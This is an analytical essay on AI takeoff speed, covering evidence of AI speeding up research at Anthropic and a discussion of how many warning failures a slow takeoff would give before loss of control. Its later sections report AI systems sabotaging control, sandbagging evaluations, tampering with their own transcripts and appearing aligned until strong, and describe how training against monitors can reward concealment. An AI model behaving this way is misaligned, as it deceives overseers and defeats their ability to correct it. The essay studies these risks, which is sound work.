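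*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also questions whether anyone can predict AI's effects from its abilities. It points out that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

Their account of learning through deployment fits driving and laboratory work much better than mathematics. AI improved sharply on FrontierMath without years of trials in mathematics departments, because computers could check the answers. AI research may be closer to mathematics in this respect, at least where a quick experiment can settle a question. AI could therefore speed up research inside AI laboratories while spreading slowly through most of the economy. It is harder to say whether the resulting AI could then learn other jobs without years of data from the field.

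According to the "sonic boom" argument, adoption of AI is slow, but its effects will arrive suddenly. A supersonic aircraft outruns its own noise, so people on the ground hear nothing until the sound reaches them all at once. AI could similarly improve faster than firms can reorganise around each generation. An AI that can do a whole job could then replace a worker with far less reorganisation than partial automation requires.

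A fast rise in AI's abilities can make economic change more abrupt, even though adoption is slow at first. Suppose firms need eight years to reorganise around AI that does a fifth of their work, but only one year to install AI that can replace a worker. If the replacements arrive three years after partial automation, few firms will have finished reorganising, and most of the effect will come in the fourth year. If they arrive fifteen years after, firms will already have had seven years of benefit from partial automation.

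The weak point of this argument is the assumption that installing a full replacement takes a single year. Davidson's reasons for delay apply to full automation too, and resistance might be stronger when whole jobs are at stake. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests, even with willing managers, unlimited tools and skilled programmers, so a hospital or a bank would probably take longer.

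Developers could also cause a sudden change by holding back their best AI systems from sale. Davidson suggests that a laboratory able to automate its own research might use its best systems for that instead of selling them. Once research stopped yielding quick gains, the laboratory would have a strong incentive to sell the systems, which might be superhuman by then. They might also help remove the remaining obstacles to wider use, for example by honestly persuading regulators that it would cure diseases.

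In 2023 Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. He thought this unlikely because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. He also expected companies to be trying hard to make money from AI in the meantime. In 2026 the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is still less than a twentieth of $3 trillion, although revenue does not capture everything that AI adds to output.

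## Is progress now speeding up, steady or slowing?

AI's benchmark scores began to rise faster around 2024, and the best public scores have risen at a roughly steady rate since. Anthropic's internal figures suggest that its models have improved faster still since October 2025, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research. At OpenAI, by contrast, the length of the real research tasks that its models can finish alone has grown slowly.

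### Benchmark scores and time horizons

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Differences this small could easily be noise, so the public scores are no evidence of a slowdown or a second acceleration.

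The 2024 speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability. On three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in the same months, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning. A better training method can steepen a trend once without any help from AI, so the 2024 speed-up is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

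An ECI point also has no obvious meaning outside the index. Naam uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. A straight line on the ECI can therefore mean exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, so people may call the same progress steady or explosive depending on which measure they use.

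METR's own series has grown at about that rate. Understanding AI reports that the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend at 50% success, though well within the margin of error. At 80% success, it was on the trend. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, warns that the fast growth since 2024 may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, which all involve coding, a skill developers put disproportionate effort into. But it adds that growth in the ECI, which covers more kinds of test, sped up at about the same time.

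Time horizons cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed later in 2026, because the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the newest models. METR could only place Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite. Estimates for the strongest models were already uncertain in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 set a record that month of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours. At 80% success its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models, so whether the release showed a large advance or almost none depends on the success rate used.

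Published time horizons can change. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that METR lowered its figure for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12 after correcting a statistical mistake. It also says reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had not solved the task legitimately. If so, the longest horizons are somewhat overstated.

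### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its models completed real research tasks inside the company, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Naam calculated that, from January to July, the task length at which the models succeeded 80% of the time without human help was about 15 minutes. On tasks shorter than 15 minutes, they succeeded alone only 86% of the time.

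Google DeepMind released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, and in November OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these to estimate horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The table compares these horizons with estimates from benchmarks and with the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Estimate | Model or period | Length of task at 80% success |
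|---|---|---|
| METR's test suite | Claude Mythos Preview | 3–4 hours |
| Rule of thumb from the ECI | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 4 hours |
| Rule of thumb from the ECI | GPT-6 Astra | About 11 hours |
| *AI 2027* | July 2026 | About 11 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks | January to July 2026 | About 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's research tasks, revised and adjusted | November release | About 16 minutes |
| Google's internal tasks | One period | About 9 minutes |

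In his November essay, Naam estimates that the horizons implied by the ECI are 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who knows the particular code might need as little as a tenth of that. OpenAI's researchers are experts on their own code. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink to about threefold and fourfold.

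Benchmarks also favour easily marked tasks, so they tend to leave out vague requests and work whose quality is a matter of judgement. At work, a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the model's tools may break. Failures from these causes can greatly shorten a horizon measured at 80% success. If one task in ten fails for reasons unrelated to its length, the model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on shorter tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem, and says that other reasonable adjustments would not change his conclusions much.

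Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every four months, as they have on METR's tasks, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. But at that rate OpenAI's horizon should have nearly tripled between January and July, and Naam found that July looked much like the period as a whole. In the revised data, OpenAI's horizon grew between June and October, though much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

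These series may understate improvement because their tasks change. As models get better, researchers are likely to trust them with messier jobs, and a messy 15-minute job can be harder than a tidy one. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. To know whether real-work horizons have stalled, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same sample of its researchers' requests.

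A model's success rate when working alone is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up the people who use it. A researcher who can spot a failure in two minutes may save hours with a model that fails one time in five. Naam notes that Anthropic's models led or collaborated on more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, yet by Anthropic's count they completed none fully autonomously. His evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that AI can already do research without people than against the claim that it has sped research up.

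### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how useful each extra ECI point has to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also assume a return on research effort of 1, which means that each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard, so research effort has to double to keep the pace constant. The 4.5-point rise must therefore double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

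To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no benefit at the start, since studies at the time had not clearly found one. For the end, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the safety documentation (system card) for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point.

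Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that making people more productive raises total research effort by less than the productivity gain, because research also needs chips. The next table shows how much these two problems could matter. A strength of 1 is just enough for the loop to sustain itself. The last column assumes that staff and chips stop growing and that λ and β are both 1.

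| Assumed gain over 16 ECI points | Research effort per point | Strength of the loop | Each doubling of efficiency takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, all of it extra research effort | +9% | 0.56 | 35% longer than the last |
| Twofold, all of it extra research effort | +4% | 0.28 | 65% longer |
| Fourfold for staff only, with a weight of one third | +3% | 0.19 | 76% longer |
| 1.4-fold, all of it extra research effort | +2% | 0.14 | 82% longer |
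| Threshold | About +15% | 1 | The same time |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, who also reported their own productivity. The weight of one third is the share of development costs spent on salaries.

Naam argues in his September essay that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the table's third and fourth rows. Naam therefore disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues less than the headline figures suggest. Modestly discounting what Anthropic's staff reported, or allowing for the chips that research needs, is enough to reconcile the two estimates.

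Other assumptions give a higher return. One estimate is that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, which even the rough estimate of 9% would exceed. But research effort may also be more than tripling each year, now that OpenAI uses much more computing power to run coding models, and that would raise the threshold again.

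An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more than the last, and they cite evidence that models are improving at research judgement. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with its researchers' choices. Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

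Taken at face value, staff surveys would put the loop past the threshold already. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the newer model is less than about 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5, a doubling of research effort would be more than enough to pass the threshold.

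There are good reasons not to believe these numbers. They come from informal Slack polls, which METR called very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a similar survey, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

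According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. Their model also suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Naam reads their results as showing that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, although they leave open how much AI contributed.

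### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outsiders had little evidence from inside a leading laboratory until METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

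Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that by early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

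METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. During the main investigation, from 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff saw Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

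Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. Mowshowitz notes that the results for public models alone could still be read as a single jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend.

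METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. At 80%, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI makes it about two thirds faster. If Anthropic is instead moving at 1.3 times its old pace, AI adds less than a quarter, and if it is moving at three times its old pace, AI more than doubles its speed. All these gains are far below the twelvefold gain that employees reported for themselves.

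The 80% applies to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the scores first began to climb faster. Some news reports have missed this distinction, such as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), which applies the 80% to the whole year's improvement.

The timing is a little awkward for METR's explanation. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the line on the chart as becoming about twice as steep around October 2025. If growing help from AI were the only cause, one would expect the line to bend upwards gradually as the models improved. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. If one of them did start it, AI's contribution must have grown as the effect of that first cause faded. That could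 well have happened, but with so few models it would be hard to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further weaknesses that METR identified. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speed-up measured against it. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the leading developers, which is easier than leading.

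The most serious weakness is secrecy, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Outsiders can at least partly examine the numbers behind the doubling on AECI, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

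### Why the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources address different questions. METR measured how fast Anthropic is progressing while it keeps adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those additions stopped. A laboratory could double its pace with AI's help and still have a loop of strength 0.56. Once staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would then take about a third longer than the last.

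METR and Naam also looked at different kinds of AI contribution. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Naam's horizons measure only what models finish alone. Assistance may be enough for a doubling, but people's time limits it, so acceleration well beyond that probably depends on unaided work, which Naam finds models do poorly.

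Garicano and Imas disagree with METR more directly about inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that leaves staff, data and the chips used for experiments and for running coding agents. Garicano and Imas emphasise the rising cost of progress, which includes some spending on these inputs. METR looked at several of these inputs privately and still gave AI most of the credit. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how much of its research spending goes to people, experiments and running models, and how quickly each part has grown.

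It seems likely that AI is noticeably speeding up research at Anthropic, but unlikely that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could yet sustain itself without more people and chips. The second judgement is less certain than it was in early 2026, because outsiders know least about the newest models.

### What forecasters expect

The shortest forecasts assume that the acceleration will compound. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, writes that a naive extrapolation on that assumption leads to superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, the next two years will bring as much progress as four years did at the old pace, compared with almost nine if its pace doubles again each year. A loop of strength below 1 gives no reason to expect such doublings unless its strength rises or the other inputs grow much faster.

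METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, chips or data would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Other forecasts extend trends in automation. Mowshowitz cites one by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can carry out research projects that take people months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. People and companies with a stake in fast progress have access to unpublished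 results, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of their confidence comes from evidence.

AI progress looks ahead of or behind the *AI 2027* scenario depending on the measure. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's doubled pace several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the real research tasks models can do alone are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario projects. The scenario's authors, members of the AI Futures Project, have since revised their forecasts, but Naam reports that they still describe it as roughly the future they expect. Mowshowitz's comparison is the more useful guide if AI assistance is enough to keep research accelerating, while Naam's is more useful if further acceleration requires AI to work for weeks without correction.

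Forecasters outside the industry have expected slower change. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

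The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for AGI, which it defines demandingly as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are compatible with rapid progress in AI research, because the last occupations could take decades longer than the first. The institute collected the forecasts in April and May, before METR's findings, and has warned that its median expert appears to underestimate progress substantially.

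Forecasters can expect rapid change without expecting an intelligence explosion. Naam expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and Noahpinion argues that at today's steady rate AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. These forecasters disagree mostly about whether the change will take a year or two or somewhat longer, and few of them expect a plateau.

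## How many visible failures would a slower path allow before loss of control?

Engineers learn to make a technology safe largely from its failures. If weak AI systems fail visibly before strong ones can escape correction, a slower takeoff should give people more failures to learn from before they lose control. A visible failure is an incident in which an AI system acts harmfully or outside its authority and people outside the developer learn of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests.

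### The argument from warning time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that most technologies that are safe today went through many errors first, such as plane crashes and rocket explosions. Society survived each accident, so engineers could fix what had gone wrong. AI could become safer in the same way, as long as people can recover from its early failures.

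Visible failures can probably happen before loss of control if weaker systems come first. A system that cannot prevent its own shutdown can still delete files, deceive a user or break into a computer. Its developers can then look for the cause and change how they train the next one. A slower path leaves more time for such failures to happen and for developers to respond to each.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* makes the main case for expecting weaker systems first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he answers the objection that a dangerous AI might hide its abilities. He argues that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, so training tends to weed out any system that holds back. In his view, before an AI can design molecular machines, earlier ones will have done something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument that developers will see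 what a system can do, but its abilities may not reveal how it would behave if nobody could stop it.

He also thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will be able to greatly speed up alignment research. A year of warning late in the takeoff might therefore be as useful as several earlier years.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. In *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022 by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems. But he argues that they have to apply those lessons to a system that nobody could safely have tested.

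He expects some problems to appear only in dangerous systems. An AI can't really choose whether to overthrow its makers until it is strong enough to succeed, so nobody can observe what a weaker one would do with that choice. He also expects many problems to arise at once from a sharp gain in capability. And once AI systems can deliberately appear aligned, they may conceal whatever problems develop later. He reasons that if deception appears about as early as the typical alignment problem of superintelligence, about half of those problems will first appear after it. That fraction is a guess, made without knowing when deception will appear. If it could come anywhere in the order, the share of problems after it could be anything from almost none to almost all.

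Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks people can learn something about alignment from experiments and failures before it. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the problems it would have hidden. If they fail to solve it, people lose control anyway. His reply is less reassuring if they solve deception late, because they would have little time left for the other problems.

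Cruder forms of deception have already appeared. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) cites studies in which AI systems sabotaged human control, underperformed on evaluations to conceal their abilities and engaged in strategic deception. Researchers can therefore study at least some dangerous behaviour early, as Christiano expected, but their remedies may not work on much stronger systems. Yudkowsky expects that training against such behaviour in a toy setting would produce patches that fail in a superintelligence.

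The answer depends largely on how different the first dangerous system is from the last safe one. Christiano thinks the change need not be drastic, because developers can keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. A slower path makes each step smaller if developers release models on a regular schedule. Suppose they release one every four months while crossing Davidson's central gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute. If the takeoff lasts 0.8 years, each model has about 46 times the effective compute of the one before. If it lasts 2.9 years, each has about three times as much, and if it lasts 12.5 years, about 1.3 times. Lessons from one model are more likely to apply to the next when the step is small.

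### A simple model

The number of useful warnings depends strongly on the length of the interval, as an invented example shows. Suppose serious visible failures happen at random, once a year on average, and people need two years to develop a working remedy for each one. The example uses three interval lengths, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of Davidson's simulated takeoffs. Davidson believes that by the end of a takeoff, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

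A failure is early enough to act on only if it happens at least two years before loss of control. The expected number of such failures is therefore the length of the interval in years minus two, or zero if the interval is shorter than two years. If the expected number is n, the chance that none happens is e⁻ⁿ.

| Length of interval | Expected failures | Early enough to act on | Chance that none is early enough |
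|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 2.9 years | 2.9 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 12.5 years | 12.5 | 10.5 | Under 0.01% |

The chance of getting no usable warning is about one half when averaged over Davidson's whole range of takeoff lengths. That is higher than the 41% in the median case because about a third of his simulated takeoffs last less than two years.

A faster response helps more reliably than more frequent failures. In the median case, a one-year response lowers the chance that no failure comes early enough to act on from 41% to 15%, and doubling the failure rate has a similar effect. In the shortest case, extra failures don't help if the response takes two years, but a six-month response would give people some chance of acting in time.

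Response time also depends on the kind of danger. Chan and colleagues expect cyber defences to be able to keep pace with attacks, since AI can speed up both. Biological threats are harder to counter, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time.

Davidson's takeoff only roughly matches the interval between the first serious AI failures and loss of control. The interval may end before takeoff does, because AI might be able to escape correction before it can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson says his framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at deception. The interval may also start earlier, because AI can fail seriously well before it can do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Starting the count three years earlier raises the number of usable failures in the median case from 0.9 to 3.9 and lowers the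 chance of having none to 2%. But the failures of those earlier systems would probably resemble the later danger less.

### Do failures come with time or with ability?

The number of visible failures may depend on how far AI has advanced rather than how many years have passed. Suppose a takeoff, fast or slow, brings three serious visible failures on average, spread evenly over its length.

| Length of interval | Average time between failures | Early enough to act on | Chance that none is early enough |
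|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | 3 months | 0 | 100% |
| 2.9 years | 12 months | 0.9 | 39% |
| 12.5 years | 50 months | 2.5 | 8% |

A slower path now gives more time to respond to each failure but does not increase the number of failures. The longest takeoff still offers the best chance of a useful warning, but it has 2.5 usable failures instead of 10.5.

Nobody has a good count of AI failures by both time and ability, but the evidence suggests that new kinds of failure appear mainly when systems gain new abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback processes, such as the scoring that developers use in training. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. Some failures also require a minimum level of skill. For example, a system cannot break into a well-defended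 company until it is good at hacking.

Heavy use also reveals many of a model's faults quickly. If a fault shows up once in ten million tasks and people give the model a million tasks a day, it will appear about once every ten days. Another year with the same model would then mostly produce failures that people had already seen. Some faults, however, appear only when people find a new use for the model or give it access to something important. Repeated failures can still help persuade people who dismissed the first one.

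The first table therefore probably overstates the number of new lessons in a long takeoff. This is clearest in a plateau, when people would have years to fix the faults of existing systems but might learn little about the faults of a much stronger one.

If failures appear as AI reaches certain levels of ability, accelerating progress also bunches them near the end of the takeoff. Suppose a takeoff lasts 12.5 years, with one failure a third of the way through the rise in ability and another two thirds of the way through. Steady progress would leave 8.3 years to respond after the first failure and 4.2 years after the second. If each third of the rise takes half as long as the one before, those times shrink to 5.4 and 1.8 years, so the second failure comes too late.

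### Would people recognise a warning?

Outsiders may learn nothing from a failure inside a company. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use AI research systems internally, and that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what to report. The public might see only the failures of weaker products while the company dealt with much stronger systems. Even the developer may miss some failures if its AI systems alter the records. In the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

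Once people learn of a failure, they may still disagree about whether it was caused by the AI's own behaviour, a careless user, a badly designed test or an ordinary software bug. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compares early signs of AGI to smoke coming from under a door, whose meaning people can always dispute. It describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where groups of three students were filling out a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

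A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but it is better at getting people to leave. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects no event in AI to have the same effect. Christiano also thinks there may be no fire alarm, although he expects researchers to learn from failures. These views are compatible, since an incident may teach specialists how to fix a fault without convincing the public that AI is dangerous. However, Yudkowsky was writing about signs that AGI is near, and an accident with identifiable victims would probably be harder to dismiss than an impressive demonstration.

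A warning must also resemble the later danger closely enough that fixing the first problem helps with the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, but says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow behaviour that could contribute to loss of control. A model can write a threat without having a plan or any means of carrying it out. Stopping a model from writing threats might do nothing to prevent an AI from quietly pursuing a harmful goal.

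According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, existing studies do not settle which combination of behaviours would show that a system is approaching loss of control. A single bad result may reflect only the conditions of one test. The paper proposes examining 13 aspects together, grouped under three factors that parallel the conditions behind harmful human conduct. This may be better than treating every incident as a separate alarm, but researchers cannot check the list against past cases because no AI has permanently escaped human control.

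These problems reduce the number of useful warnings. Suppose that in half of the visible failures, people both correctly attribute the failure to the AI and learn something that applies to stronger systems. The chance of no useful warning then rises from 41% to 64% in the median case of the first table, and from 8% to 28% in the longest takeoff of the second table.

A long series of contained failures can also make people overconfident. If people have contained ten serious failures in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from past cases, puts the chance that they fail to contain the next one at 1 in 12. After 40, the estimate falls to 1 in 42. But the rule assumes that the next failure is like the earlier ones. A failure of a much stronger system may not be, so people could become more confident as the danger increased.

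### Systems that behave well until they are strong

A misaligned AI might behave well during testing so that it gets deployed, then behave badly once it has a good chance of gaining power. Carlsmith expects systems to make fewer detectable mistakes about when to misbehave as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, other things being equal. He adds that detection methods can improve too. The number of visible failures could therefore rise or fall as AI becomes more dangerous.

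Commercial pressure keeps some dangerous systems off the market but not others. Nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that killed cats, so a developer would have to fix that fault before selling the robot. Carlsmith worries more about systems that are useful and well behaved enough to deploy but would seek power in some circumstances. Christiano similarly expects that developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure may not force them to solve it in time.

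If AI systems wait for a good opportunity to escape human control, warnings will come mainly from those that misjudge their chances. People get useful evidence when they catch an AI trying to copy itself to an outside computer, but not when an AI correctly concludes it would be caught and never tries. One advantage of a slower path is that it may lengthen the period in which systems are capable enough to try but not skilled enough to succeed. Nobody knows how long that period would last, even on a slow path.

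Developers could accidentally end this period by training systems not to get caught. Suppose they penalise a model whenever a monitoring tool detects a plan to deceive them. MIRI's essay warns that such training selects partly for fewer bad plans and partly for plans that are harder to detect. Fewer detected plans could then mean that the model had become either safer or better at concealment. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some monitoring tools out of training, although a capable enough system might evade those too.

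A slow takeoff could also end abruptly if misaligned AI systems wait before acting against humans. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson) suggests that their impact could rise suddenly when they first collectively realise that they can disempower humanity. Years of gradual growth without serious incidents would therefore be only weak evidence of safety.

### Uneven ability and late jumps

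Uneven progress could provide an early warning. Chan and colleagues note that AI may become superhuman in narrow areas, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. For example, people might catch an AI breaking into computers while it still lacked the skills to get money, persuade people to help it or survive outside its developer's data centre.

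But one strong ability could shorten the interval. An AI that is excellent at hacking might escape shutdown even if it cannot run a business. If this happened halfway through Davidson's median takeoff, the interval would be about a year and a half, so any failure within it would leave less than two years to respond. People who judged the system by its weaker skills might also underestimate it. Still, an escaped AI needs computers to run on and people might find it, so an early escape could be a serious warning rather than a permanent loss of control.

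If a plateau ends in a jump, the length of the path also overstates the number of useful warnings. Suppose AI stands still for ten years, and then a new method takes it from harmless to uncontrollable in one year. At one failure a year, nine would come early enough to leave two years for a response. But none of the nine would involve the new method, which would exist only in the last year. Something similar could happen without a plateau. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that a way to produce much better training data could disrupt gradual progress, and expects a jump to superintelligence at the end.

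Some lessons from the old systems would still apply after the change of method. Stronger computer security, a duty to report incidents and practice at shutting down systems quickly would help against almost any kind of AI. But methods for controlling the internal workings of language models might help very little if the new AI worked differently.

### What a slower path costs

A slower takeoff gives rivals more time to catch up. If progress is steady, a company one year behind the leader trails by about a third of the total progress in a 2.9-year takeoff, but by only about 8% in a 12.5-year takeoff. More developers would therefore be close to the dangerous level in the slower takeoff when the first one reached it.

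The more developers there are, the greater the chance that at least one is careless. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the first developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did would be 47%. Carlsmith points out that the risks would not be fully independent. If alignment turned out to be easy, for example, it would be easier for everyone. With the same 10% risk for each developer, this correlation would put the chance that at least one lost control below 47%.

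Close rivals may also push one another to take risks. A company that spends an extra year on safety could lose its lead, and its competitors may cut testing under the same pressure. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously but notes that pharmaceutical companies compete without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. Chan and colleagues think wider access to AI could also help prevent any one company or state from gaining unchecked power.

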